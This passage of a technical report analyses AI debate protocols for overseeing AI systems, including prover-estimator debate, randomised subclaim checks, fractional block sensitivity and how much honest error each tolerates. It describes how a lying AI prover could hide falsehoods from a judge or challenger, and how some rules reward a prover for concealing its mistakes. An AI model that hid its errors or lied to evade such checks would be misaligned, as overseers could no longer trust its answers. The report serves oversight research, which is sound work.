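The two-state model gives a rough idea of how large the difference would have to be. In each round, a liar has some chance of finding a convincing reply to a good argument, and an honest debater has some chance of finding one to a bad argument. If these chances are equal, the honest side wins half of long debates. If the honest debater's chance is twice the liar's, the honest side wins two-thirds, so meeting Demski's threshold would give it only a modest advantage. To win 95% of the time, the honest side would need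 a chance 19 times the liar's.

Demski and Shah also discussed whether a challenger should have to say exactly what is wrong. Demski imagined a debater who argues that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and who supports each step with another of the same kind, without end. This debater can't find a mistake in the opponent's proof that 2 + 2 = 4, but insists there must be one because his own argument leads to 5. Shah preferred rules that require each side to rebut specific claims, as recursive debate does. But an honest challenger who faces an obfuscated argument can't name the faulty step either, so such a rule would also block his challenge.

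### Game theory with imperfect players

Game theorists have ways to analyse players who make mistakes. One is trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) defines for a general class of games. It assumes that every player has some small chance of making each possible move by accident, and the equilibrium is what the players' best strategies approach as those chances shrink to zero. Another is quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. No published work appears to have applied either idea to mistakes by AI debaters.

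Occasional mistakes, which game theorists call "trembling hands", would matter most for the losing side, because a debater who lies could still win if the opponent slips, while conceding guarantees a loss. Demski raised this problem in his exchange with Shah. It suggests that near the equilibrium, the truth could win most debates while the losing side kept lying, contrary to the hope that both sides would try to be honest.

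*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses quantal response to model a person who consults several AI systems and then decides what to do. The person chooses imperfectly, but the AI systems select their strategies without error. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to model randomness in who wins the debate as a whole. The experiments in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) added noise to the judge's scores and the debaters' choice of words to test whether this would help the debaters.

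The formal theory in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) covers only optimal play. The paper calls a debate ε-truth promoting if the winning answer is within ε of the truth when both debaters play optimally, so ε measures errors in the answer, not in the play. It also shows that when two players take turns revealing true facts to a judge, N turns each are enough if the answer depends on at most N facts, because either player can reveal everything relevant. A debater with ten turns and six relevant facts can therefore waste four turns and still establish the answer. In a recursive debate, however, a wasted turn can lose the debate, because each choice determines what the debaters will argue about next.

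The published model most like the two-state one is about ordinary discussion, without a judge or a winner. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two people who want to hold true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each argument rules out some combination of beliefs. With a certain probability, the debaters accept an invalid argument that rules out the truth, and no later argument can bring it back. Without errors, the best way to reach the truth is for both people to keep making arguments that challenge their own beliefs. When errors are possible, less argumentative strategies do better in long debates, because the debate often ends in a stalemate before anyone has ruled out the truth. At high error rates, refusing to debate becomes the equilibrium under a wide range of conditions.

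## Arguments that survive a few wrong subclaims

One false subclaim loses the debate only if the conclusion depends on it. If the argument requires every subclaim to be true, the conclusion always does, but debaters can argue in other ways, for instance by offering many pieces of evidence and claiming that most of them hold. Some researchers would therefore change the rules so that a prover can win only with an argument whose conclusion would still hold if a few subclaims were wrong. A more fragile argument would not win, even if every part of it were true.

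Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and yet collapses if one judgment changes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) agree in *How to Avoid Debate*, although they want to do without the second debater. They argue that because people make mistakes, a result that would change with a few human answers does not mean much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientists already use this kind of test in meta-analyses, where they drop each study in turn and see how much the overall finding changes.

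### How much hangs on each subclaim

Li and colleagues use the example of a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them meet this standard. For her conclusion to be wrong, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to meet it, leaving 49, short of a majority. If she had claimed only 50, one failure would be enough.

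A group of subclaims forms a *sensitive block* if changing all the answers in the group would change the conclusion. Here any 17 of the 66 papers form one. Block sensitivity, a simple measure of fragility, is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. In this case it is three, because three blocks of 17 leave only 15 papers, too few for a fourth.

*Fractional block sensitivity* makes use of the leftovers by letting the blocks overlap. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w(B) of zero or more, and the weights of all the blocks that contain a given subclaim may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ (rho), is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

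ρ = max Σ w(B), subject to Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks containing i, for every subclaim i.

If every block of 17 papers gets the same weight, the total weight can reach 66/17, or about 3.9. In a very large literature with two-thirds of the papers in favour, a quarter of the supporting papers would have to fail to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. For the rule "all n must be true", each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, and these n blocks don't overlap, so ρ is n.

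The same calculation for other cases with 99 papers gives:

| Alice's argument | Failures that would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 99 in favour | 50 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote, 66 in favour | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority vote, 60 in favour | 11 | 5.5 |
| Majority vote, 55 in favour | 6 | 9.2 |
| Majority vote, 50 in favour | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 |

So a majority vote isn't automatically robust. The value of ρ depends on the answers as well as the rule, which can also help a prover. If Alice says an "all must be true" claim is false and points to the one subclaim that fails, her conclusion depends only on that subclaim, so ρ is 1.

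The measure predates its use in debate. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) traces it to two independent papers on the complexity of yes-or-no functions. Up to a constant factor, it equals the number of answers a random checker must look up to have at least an even chance of rejecting any set of answers that leads to a different conclusion. This kind of check is close to what a judge needs from a debate.

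Brown-Cohen and colleagues arrived at the same quantity through probabilities. They call a split ρ-stable if small doubts about the subclaims can add up to only limited doubt about the claim above:

if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

This must hold however the errors are correlated. Suppose that exactly one of n subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has only a 1/n chance of being false, but a conclusion that requires all of them to be true is certainly wrong. In the vote with 66 papers in favour, the conclusion could be certainly wrong only if at least one paper had a 26% chance of failing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the smallest ρ for which a split is stable equals the split's fractional block sensitivity.

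### Prover-estimator debate

Their protocol takes away the challenger's job of finding the false subclaim. Bob, now the estimator, only gives probabilities, and Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue. A debate with d splits goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability then produces a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, she gets a small opening reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.
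2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
3. She splits the claim into q subclaims. Bob forecasts the answers to all of them, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's forecast gives each subclaim a provisional answer, and the aggregation rule turns these into a result for the claim, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
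5. Alice receives the result minus Bob's earlier probability if she called it too low, the reverse if she called it too high, and nothing if she called it about right. This amount is multiplied by a stake, which is 1/ρᵈ at the first split. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.
6. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes the one in dispute, the stake grows by a factor of ρ, and the debaters return to step 2.
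7. At the bottom, the judge's answer replaces the random draw, and the stake is 1.

Nobody checks the truth until the last step. Before then, Alice earns money if Bob's forecast for the parts differs from what he said about the whole and she correctly predicted the direction of the difference.

An example shows why the stakes grow by a factor of exactly ρ. Suppose ρ is 4 and there are two splits, so the opening reward is 1/64 and the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The right answer is "yes", Alice knows this, and Bob dishonestly gives "yes" a probability of 20%. This lie of 80 percentage points cuts Alice's expected opening reward by 0.0125.

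Alice now calls Bob's probability too low. If he forecasts the subclaims truthfully, the result is yes and he loses 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05. He could avoid this loss by adjusting his forecasts to fit his 20%, but since the split is 4-stable, he must then be wrong by at least 20 points on some subclaim, and Alice pursues that one. If he tells the truth at the second split, he loses 0.2 × 1/4, which is also 0.05. If he keeps lying, he must be wrong by at least 5 points on something that the judge will settle, and he loses 0.05 × 1. He can shrink the lie by a factor of four at each level, but the stake (1/16, then 1/4, then 1) grows by the same factor. Wherever he stops, he loses at least four times what he gained by lying.

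With the same stakes and two splits of the form "all 99 must be true", Bob could divide the lie into much smaller errors. He would need an error of less than one point on each subclaim at the first split, and less than a hundredth of a point at the second. He would lose less than 0.0001 by lying and save 0.0125. Alice would earn about a fifth of what she would against a truthful estimator, even though everything she said was correct.

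### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1, the main result of the paper, has two halves. Completeness concerns a prover who can answer every subclaim in her tree correctly and whose splits are all ρ-stable. If each of these conditions holds for all but a fraction γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them she has a strategy with

expected reward ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.

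Soundness holds for any prover, honest or not, and for any small margin η. There is always an estimator, built from a limited number of calls to the prover's own abilities, that keeps her to

average reward < (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

In the example with two splits, a truthful prover earns at least 0.0156 per debate. A prover who answers 30% of the questions incorrectly can be limited to 0.0109 plus the margin.

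Only the first half of the guarantee requires a stable argument. A dishonest debater gains nothing from a fragile argument, so the stability requirement makes debate less useful but no less safe. The protocol's designers see this as its main attraction.

Soundness also covers obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten intervals. Bob gives each interval a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice can only guess which one does, so she will probably pick one without a factor, and Bob's probability for it will be wrong by only 10 points. If she splits that interval into ten and picks again, he will be wrong by about one point. He loses very little because he never claimed to know where the flaw was.

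In general, Bob needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the true answers. To construct them, the proof starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever a test built from a few calls to Alice can distinguish them from the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this process ends after a limited number of corrections, however hard the subclaims are.

Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would still have to find it. Guan and Hou (2026) made the first such attempt in *When Debate Fails*, training a model with one billion parameters, and did not get truthful reasoning.

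The guaranteed estimator can also be very large. It has to represent a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and the bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q). With ten subclaims per split, this factor is about a billion. The theorem is therefore useful only when each split has few subclaims, which rules out a vote among 99 papers. The guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly with depth. With ρ at 4 and five splits, it is 1/4,096, while the reward from the last round alone can be up to 1, so trainers would need many debates to see that honesty was rewarded.

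### The correction of July 2026

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the theorem in 2025 with a different definition of stability and corrected an error in it in July 2026. The original definition limited the estimator's error on *conditional* probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to the subclaims before it. The corrected definition limits the error on *marginal* probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true.

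When errors can occur together, it matters a lot whether a limit on Bob's doubt applies after every possible set of earlier answers or only to each subclaim's overall probability. Suppose that nine subclaims are all true, that a majority is enough for the conclusion, and that Bob may give each subclaim at most a 1% chance of being false. If the limit applies whatever the earlier answers were, he can give at most about a one in 80 million chance to five or more being false. If it applies only to the overall probabilities, he can forecast a 1.8% chance that a randomly chosen five of the nine are false, and otherwise that none are. Each subclaim then has only a 1% chance of being false, but Bob's doubt about the conclusion is almost twice that.

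Alice can pursue only one subclaim at a time, so she sees only the small errors. A definition that ignores such forecasts overstates her protection.

The 2025 theorem used a ρ of one half, so doubt would shrink at each level up the tree, which is impossible with marginal probabilities. If any set of wrong answers could overturn a conclusion, Bob can forecast that they are all wrong together, which makes the conclusion at least as doubtful as each of them. The smallest possible ρ is therefore 1. In the corrected theorem, doubt can grow at every level, and the rising stakes have to compensate for it.

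### Sampling a subclaim to check

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob is a challenger again. At each level:

1. Alice splits the claim and answers every subclaim. Her answers must lead to the conclusion she has already stated, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ from the aggregation rule and Alice's answers. If it is above a limit set in advance, she loses at once, even if all her answers are right.
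3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using weights that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

At the bottom, the judge answers the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer agrees.

Bob gets his weights from a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. He assigns each subclaim an amount of attention t(i), which can't be negative, and tries to spend as little as possible:

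minimise Σ t(i), subject to Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the subclaims in each sensitive block.

So any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion must receive at least one unit of attention in total. The smallest total attention across all subclaims that achieves this is ρ, because this program is the dual of the one that defines ρ. Bob then draws each subclaim with probability t(i)/ρ.

In the vote with 66 papers in favour, each supporting paper gets 1/17 of a unit and the other 33 papers get none. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, and Bob has at least a 26% chance of drawing a wrong one.

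The weights matter more when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose Alice's argument also depends on one definition, without which the papers are irrelevant. The definition is a sensitive block by itself, so it adds a full unit to ρ, raising it from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob now checks the definition about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2% of the time. AISI's list of open problems describes this kind of argument, which is mostly robust but has a fragile point.

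The protocol therefore allows a conclusion to depend on a single subclaim. Each such subclaim adds 1 to ρ. With a limit of 10, Alice could include six of them alongside the 99 papers, but she couldn't rely on dozens.

The proof that Bob can catch a liar is short. Suppose the claim in dispute is false. Alice's answers to the subclaims lead to the false conclusion, while the true answers would lead to the right one. The answers she has wrong therefore form a sensitive block. That block receives at least one unit of Bob's attention out of a total of at most ρ, so he draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He is then in the same position one level down. After d levels,

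chance of catching a wrong prover ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

In a tree with 99 subclaims at each split and three levels, there are 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. If ρ is at most 4, Bob catches a liar in at least one in every 64 debates on average. This is much better than searching the whole tree, but a liar could still win 63 out of 64 debates. At that rate, the judge would need to run 191 debates on the same question to have a 95% chance of catching her at least once, and each debate would give an honest prover more chances to make a mistake.

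This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the prover-estimator theorem. It holds however Alice chooses her lies, and Bob needs no estimator trained specifically against her.

### Spot checks without a challenger

Chen and colleagues use error tolerance to let a single AI system prove its result to a person without an opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers in it change. To prove the result of such a computation, the system first commits cryptographically to every human judgment its argument uses, so that it can't alter any of them later. It then proves, with another cryptographic tool, that these judgments lead to its conclusion. Finally, the person checks a random sample of the judgments.

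If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the judgments must be wrong. If ε is 1%, checking 299 judgments at random gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The number of checks is the same whether the argument contains ten thousand judgments or a million, although the AI system still has to produce every judgment.

Li and colleagues note that this robustness condition is a special case of theirs in which every subclaim gets equal weight. Equal weights can make a decisive error hard to find, as the example with the definition shows. If one definition and 99 papers support a conclusion, a wrong answer about the definition alone can overturn it. Someone choosing answers uniformly at random would have to check 95 of the 100 for a 95% chance of including the definition. Bob's weighted draw picks the definition one time in five.

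### Why fewer questions will not do

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can greatly improve on ρᵈ questions if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge can put questions to it but cannot see how it produces the answers. This holds even if the checking side, an honest Bob working with the judge, sees the entire tree in advance and can question Alice as much as it likes. The checking side can ask for only m human judgments.

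These m questions spread the checkers' attention over the bottom of the tree. Sensitivity multiplies from level to level, so if every split has a ρ of at least 4, a three-level tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least 64. Some set of bottom answers that could overturn the original claim therefore receives at most 1/64 of the attention.

In a second hypothetical world, human judgment differs on exactly this set, and the original claim is true in one world and false in the other. The checkers can't tell the two worlds apart unless they ask about something in the set. With m questions, the probability that they do is at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 95% of the time in both worlds, they need at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions, or 58 in this tree. If every split had the form "all 99 must be true", they would need more than 873,000 out of 970,299.

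The result assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different. If they all asked the same thing, one answer would settle them.

It also assumes that judgments have no structure that a protocol could exploit. Chen and colleagues show that if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a single query at a random point is enough, however delicate the prover's argument is. A database can be encoded this way. Li and colleagues doubt that anything similar is possible for human judgment, since it would require being able to "read the code" behind a person's opinions. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about judges would help, or whether Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

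### Correct arguments that these rules reject

The drawback of these protocols is that an honest prover can lose with a correct argument. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, it is justified by the agreed standard, but Alice can't establish it this way under any reasonable limit on ρ. The same is true of a long mathematical proof, because every step has to be right.

Splitting a proof more gradually doesn't solve the problem. If Alice repeatedly halves a proof with a million steps, each split has only two subclaims, so ρ is 2, which almost any limit would allow. But over the 20 splits, ρᵈ is 2²⁰, slightly more than a million. If one step is wrong, Bob has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, no better than picking a step at random. The limit on ρ is meaningful only together with the depth of the tree.

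Beth Barnes, who helped discover the obfuscation problem, made a similar point in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) informal account of the protocol. She wrote that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest. She read the original definition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected definition allows some accumulation, but the judge then needs more debates.

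Barnes also objected, more basically, that a judge can always avoid being fooled by an obfuscated argument by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw. For her, the problem had always been to distinguish long, delicate honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and she thought the protocol did not solve the examples from her original work. Irving agreed that obfuscation could still be a problem for recursive methods in practice. On this reading, the theorem proves that a cautious policy is safe, but how useful it is depends on how many true answers have arguments that survive a few wrong subclaims.

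Nobody knows how many arguments can survive a few wrong subclaims. Barnes thought that the human debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested a harder case, in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook, but the judge can't. A liar can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest side has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

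Debaters could avoid the problem for long mathematical proofs by writing them in a formal language such as Lean. A program then verifies every step, so people don't have to judge any of them, even in a proof of a million steps. The debaters could treat "the program accepts this proof" as one subclaim. They would still have to argue about whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, but that adds only one fragile point. The proof of the prover-estimator theorem is itself delicate, since one mistake about which probabilities to limit invalidated the theorem as first stated. In their acknowledgments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues jokingly thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

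Machine checking works for mathematics and for software with a precise specification. A contract whose meaning depends on where a comma is placed is just as vulnerable to a small error, but no program can check whether it means what the parties intended.

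## How much honest error the error-tolerant protocols allow

Alice counts 66 papers in favour of her statistical assumption, and her conclusion would still be right if 16 of them were flawed. But she can lose the debate over a single flawed paper. Even when a conclusion would hold despite a few wrong subclaims, a prover who states one can lose, because the debate may examine that subclaim.

### How a harmless mistake loses

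Suppose 65 papers meet the agreed standard and Alice counts a 66th by mistake. Her conclusion is still true by a wide margin. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Bob's random draw has a 1 in 66 chance of picking the bad paper, but a dishonest Bob who recognises that paper can choose it deliberately. As in the prime count, Alice must then either contradict her earlier answer and lose at once, or invent answers that fit it. If she invents them, she is in the same position as a liar, whom the random draw often fails to catch.

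The opposite mistake, overlooking a paper that qualifies, can be worse. Suppose that 66 papers qualify but Alice claims only 65. It would then take only 16 failures to overturn her conclusion, which raises ρ from 3.9 to 65/16, or 4.06. If the limit on ρ is 4, she loses immediately, whatever Bob draws. A limit of 5 would let her overlook four papers, but over three levels it would also cut the guaranteed chance of catching a liar from one in 64 to one in 125. But she can calculate ρ before she commits herself, and a value just over the limit would be a reason to check the papers again.

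Neither completeness proof covers such mistakes. Li and colleagues assume that the honest prover can solve every subclaim in her tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the corresponding condition *A-provability*, where A is the set of strategies available to the prover. A way of splitting up problems is A-provable with probability 1 − γ if a single strategy in A gets the original question, every subclaim and every basic fact right for at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions.

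The allowance γ applies to whole questions, not individual answers, so one wrong subclaim anywhere in the tree puts the question outside the guarantee. In the tree with four subclaims at each split and six levels, independent errors at a rate of 0.1% would put 99.6% of questions outside it. The theorem requires γ to be below one half, which for this tree means independent errors in fewer than about one in 7,900 answers. The same number of errors would put fewer questions outside the guarantee if they were concentrated in a few questions.

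A second theorem in the same paper, about what training would reach, is stricter. It guarantees wrong answers on less than a fraction 5ε of questions at an approximate equilibrium, provided that at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions contain a subclaim the prover can't answer. The same limit applies to questions with an unstable split. To keep wrong answers below 5% with ρ at 4, the limit is one question in 25,600 with three splits and one in 1.6 million with six.

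The spot checks of Chen and colleagues show most clearly that a protocol can reject an argument even when its errors are too few to affect its conclusion. In the earlier example, a person makes 299 random checks on an argument that can tolerate 1% wrong judgments. If the honest system gets 0.1% of the judgments wrong, its conclusion still holds, but the person finds an error and rejects the conclusion 26% of the time. To keep that risk below 5%, the system must get no more than about 0.017% of the judgments wrong, which is about a sixtieth of what the argument can tolerate.

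### What the challenger gains

The challenger's position is much better. Since he only has to know how to sample, not which subclaim is false, his remaining slip under the rules of Li and colleagues is to draw with slightly wrong weights. Their proof shows how much that costs. If Bob's weights are off by at most δ, meaning that no group of subclaims falls short of its proper probability by more than δ, then

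chance of catching a liar ≥ (1/ρ − δ)ᵈ.

When ρ is 4 and there are three levels, an error of one percentage point lowers the guarantee from one in 64 to one in 72, and an error of five points lowers it to one in 125, both of which are tolerable losses.

Overlooking a subclaim on which everything depends is far more serious. In the argument that relies on a definition as well as the papers, Bob might not notice that the definition matters and so never draw it. Alice could then safely put her only lie there. A program can do the arithmetic once the debaters have agreed on an aggregation rule, so the danger lies in misreading an argument written in ordinary language.

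*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a safeguard that Bob could use. In the paper, a person questions a single AI model before deciding whether to accept its claim. The person can follow up on anything that looks suspicious, but with a fixed probability asks a reference question instead, such as one drawn at random from a complete list of requirements. The guarantee comes entirely from the reference questions, so it holds even if following up on suspicions never reveals a problem.

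Bob could toss a coin at every level to decide between the prescribed draw and his own judgment, but his guaranteed chance of catching a liar would fall to (1/8)³, or one in 512. Tossing once before the debate starts and keeping to the result raises the guarantee to half of 1/64, or one in 128. If the lies are easy to see and he identifies a false subclaim 99% of the time using his own judgment, he catches the liar in 49% of debates by tossing once, compared with 24% by tossing at every level.

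If Bob is allowed to use his judgment, a dishonest Bob can use it to look for Alice's mistakes. With 99 subclaims at each split and three levels, he sees 297 of her answers. If she gets 0.1% of answers wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one of those 297 is wrong.

### Leaving the choice to chance

A simple variant removes this danger by leaving no one to hunt for Alice's mistakes. A program calculates the weights from the aggregation rule and her answers, and a source of randomness that neither side can influence draws the subclaim. The tolerance calculation for this variant is original to this report.

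Suppose that the answer drawn at each level has at most a chance h of being wrong, and that Alice's slips don't make her fail the consistency check or exceed the limit on ρ. Over d levels, her chance of losing is then at most d × h. This holds even if her slips tend to occur together, since it only adds up the chances at each level. A liar loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, by the theorem of Li and colleagues. An honest prover with a true answer is therefore sure to do better than a liar as long as

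d × h < 1/ρᵈ, or h < 1/(d × ρᵈ).

| ρ | Levels | A liar loses at least | Slip rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | 0.52% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.033% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002% |

At ρ = 4 and three levels, a prover who is right 99.5% of the time just about qualifies. With six levels, she could make only one mistake in about 25,000 answers. The number of subclaims at each split doesn't appear in the formula, so a vote among 99 papers is no harder for her than a vote among nine with the same ρ. Adding levels does make her task harder, because each one multiplies the liar's chance of escape and gives the honest prover another chance to make a mistake.

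These limits are pessimistic because they compare Alice with the best-hidden lie. To be caught only once in 64 debates, a liar must state as few falsehoods as possible at every level. If she claims that 66 of the 99 papers qualify when only 33 do, half of the papers she counts in favour don't qualify. If her lies are that crude at all three levels, she loses one debate in eight, and an honest prover can tolerate a slip rate of about 4.2%.

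The limits also assume that a drawn mistake always costs Alice the debate and that the liar makes no mistakes of her own. The two-state model used earlier for debates in which both sides slip can drop both assumptions. Suppose that, after a slip, Alice defends her false answer as skilfully as a liar would, and that a liar who has escaped onto true ground can slip there. The liar's chance of losing then exceeds the honest prover's by

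(1/ρ − h)ᵈ,

which stays positive for any slip rate below 1/ρ, or 25% when ρ is 4. At a slip rate of 1% and three levels, a prover who starts with the truth and covers up her accidents loses 1.3% of debates. The equally fallible liar loses 2.7%. A prover who starts with the truth and goes on telling it after a mistake loses 3.0%, more than the liar does.

So these rules can favour a true opening answer but penalise a prover for admitting later errors. A prover trained under them would have a reason to learn to hide its accidental errors, which takes the same skills as lying.

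### When the judge needs a firm verdict

Training may favor honesty as long as the honest prover is less likely to lose than a liar, but that advantage alone isn't enough for a judge to decide whether to believe a particular answer. The judge has to repeat the debate to decide that, and each repetition gives the honest prover another chance to make a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee that includes this cost. In their model, an honest AI system answers the question in round m adequately with probability at least aₘ, and the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least cₘ. One failed check is enough for rejection. If K passed checks are enough for acceptance, the chance that the person accepts a true claim is at least

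a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but each one multiplies the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim by another number below 1, so a review can be too short or too long. In one example, a correctly performed check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time, the system always answers adequately, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check. If the person wants to accept false claims at most 10% of the time and reject true ones at most 20% of the time, any fixed length from two to eleven checks is guaranteed to meet both targets.

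The range is that wide because each check is strong. A randomised debate with ρ at 4 and three levels is such a weak check that the judge needs the 191 debates calculated earlier to catch a well-hidden lie 95% of the time. If a single loss means rejection, an honest prover wins all of them at least 95% of the time only if her slip rate is below about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Above that rate, the bounds don't guarantee both 95% targets for any number of debates. Making the verdict reliable this way makes the requirement on the prover almost sixty times stricter.

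### Wrong calls in prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice's mistake is instead to misjudge whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, which turns a gain into a loss of the same size. When his probability is exactly right, she can neither gain nor lose in the last round. A dishonest Bob who wants to profit from her mistakes must therefore give a wrong probability and risk a loss if she judges it correctly.

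With ρ = 4 and three splits (d = 3), the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ = 1/256, or about 0.004.

1. Bob tells the truth until the last split, where he has correctly given a true claim a probability of 100%. The honest strategy in the published proof always calls a true claim's probability too low, even here.
2. Bob now gives each important subclaim a 25% chance of being false, arranged so that the conclusion comes out false every time. Alice loses the full stake at this split, which is 1/4.
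3. Alice picks a subclaim on which Bob is wrong by 25 points. If she calls the direction correctly, the judge's answer earns her 1/4, and she is left with her opening reward of 1/256.
4. If she calls it wrongly, she loses another 1/4.

The wrong call makes a difference of 2/ρ, or 0.5, which is 128 times the honest reward. If she makes such a call with probability h, she loses 2h/ρ on average, so her expected reward stays positive only while

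h < 1/(2ρᵈ).

That is 0.78% with three splits and 0.012% with six. This calculation is also original. The result depends on ρ and depth in nearly the same way as in the randomised variant, because in both protocols the honest side's guaranteed advantage shrinks by a factor of ρ at every level.

Here h is the chance that the final call is wrong, which can be much higher than the chance that any one answer is wrong. In the proof, Alice pursues the subclaim on which Bob's probability looks furthest from the truth. Suppose she wrongly believes that one of nine subclaims is true, and Bob gives it a 25% chance. He seems to be off by 75 points on that subclaim and only 25 points on the others, so she pursues it, calls his probability too low, and loses 1/4. A mistake on any of the nine answers could mislead her this way, which lowers the limit with three splits to about 0.09% per answer.

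Alice has some defences that the proof doesn't use. If she disagreed with Bob by a large margin, she could recheck the subclaim before choosing it. She could also call his accurate 100% "about right", which would have lost her nothing at the last split. Bob might respond by making that earlier probability slightly wrong, and the proof has no rule for how large an error she should call out.

Honest estimators need similar precision. In the last round, a lying prover who can predict which way Bob is wrong earns the full size of his error. If his probability for the last subclaim is off by one percentage point in a predictable direction, she earns 0.01, more than twice the reward an honest prover is guaranteed with three splits. To keep her reward below the honest prover's, her total gain from predictable errors across the debate must be less than 0.004 with three splits, or 0.00006 with six.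 Random errors do no harm on average if she can't predict their direction.

The soundness theorem includes a margin η, the extra reward a prover might gain from the estimator's errors. For lying to earn less reward than honesty, η must be small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. The bound on the estimator's size grows as d²/η², so at ρ = 4, going from three splits to six makes the bound about 16,000 times larger.

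### Two problems for theorists

One open problem AISI lists for prover-estimator debate is whether the completeness proof can work with a less accurate prover. The proof requires accuracy because the prover has to know which subclaim to pursue. A solution would have to keep her reward positive when some of her answers are wrong, perhaps by letting her act more cautiously where she is unsure.

A related proposal in the same list is to prove that debaters are honest rather than correct. On a question that nobody can answer perfectly, the current theorems allow the debate to end in any answer. AISI would like a guarantee that debate at least produces the model's best guess. In its first attempt at a definition, a prover is honest if no small computation built from the prover's own abilities can distinguish its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. By this definition,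 a mistake that the prover could not have noticed would not count as dishonest.

The other main problem is to find a *threshold theorem* for arguments in ordinary language. In computing, threshold theorems show that if each component fails less often than some fixed rate, engineers can make a long computation reliable by adding redundancy. AISI asks for a similar way to turn fragile arguments into stable ones. Unlike the slip limits calculated above, which shrink with every level, a true threshold would stay the same at any depth of debate.

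The randomised variant shows how much redundancy could help. Suppose every claim rests on several sound pieces of evidence, each sufficient by itself. The claim is overturned only if all of them fail, so ρ is 1. A liar then has to lie about every piece, so any draw catches her, and the slip limit is 1/d, or 17% with six levels. Few claims have that much support. Chen and colleagues suggest milder forms of redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but they too leave open how to turn this idea into a theory.

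Redundancy helps only if the copies don't all fail for the same reason. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate got its stability from majority votes over independent pieces of evidence, but the corrected version drops this construction. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* objects that a prover could supply evidence that only looks independent. It is a forum post by someone outside the field, and no specialist had checked its argument. AISI treats the same problem as a separate research topic, since ten studies that share one faulty dataset may look like ten reasons to believe a claim.

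## Whether it is enough to be right on average

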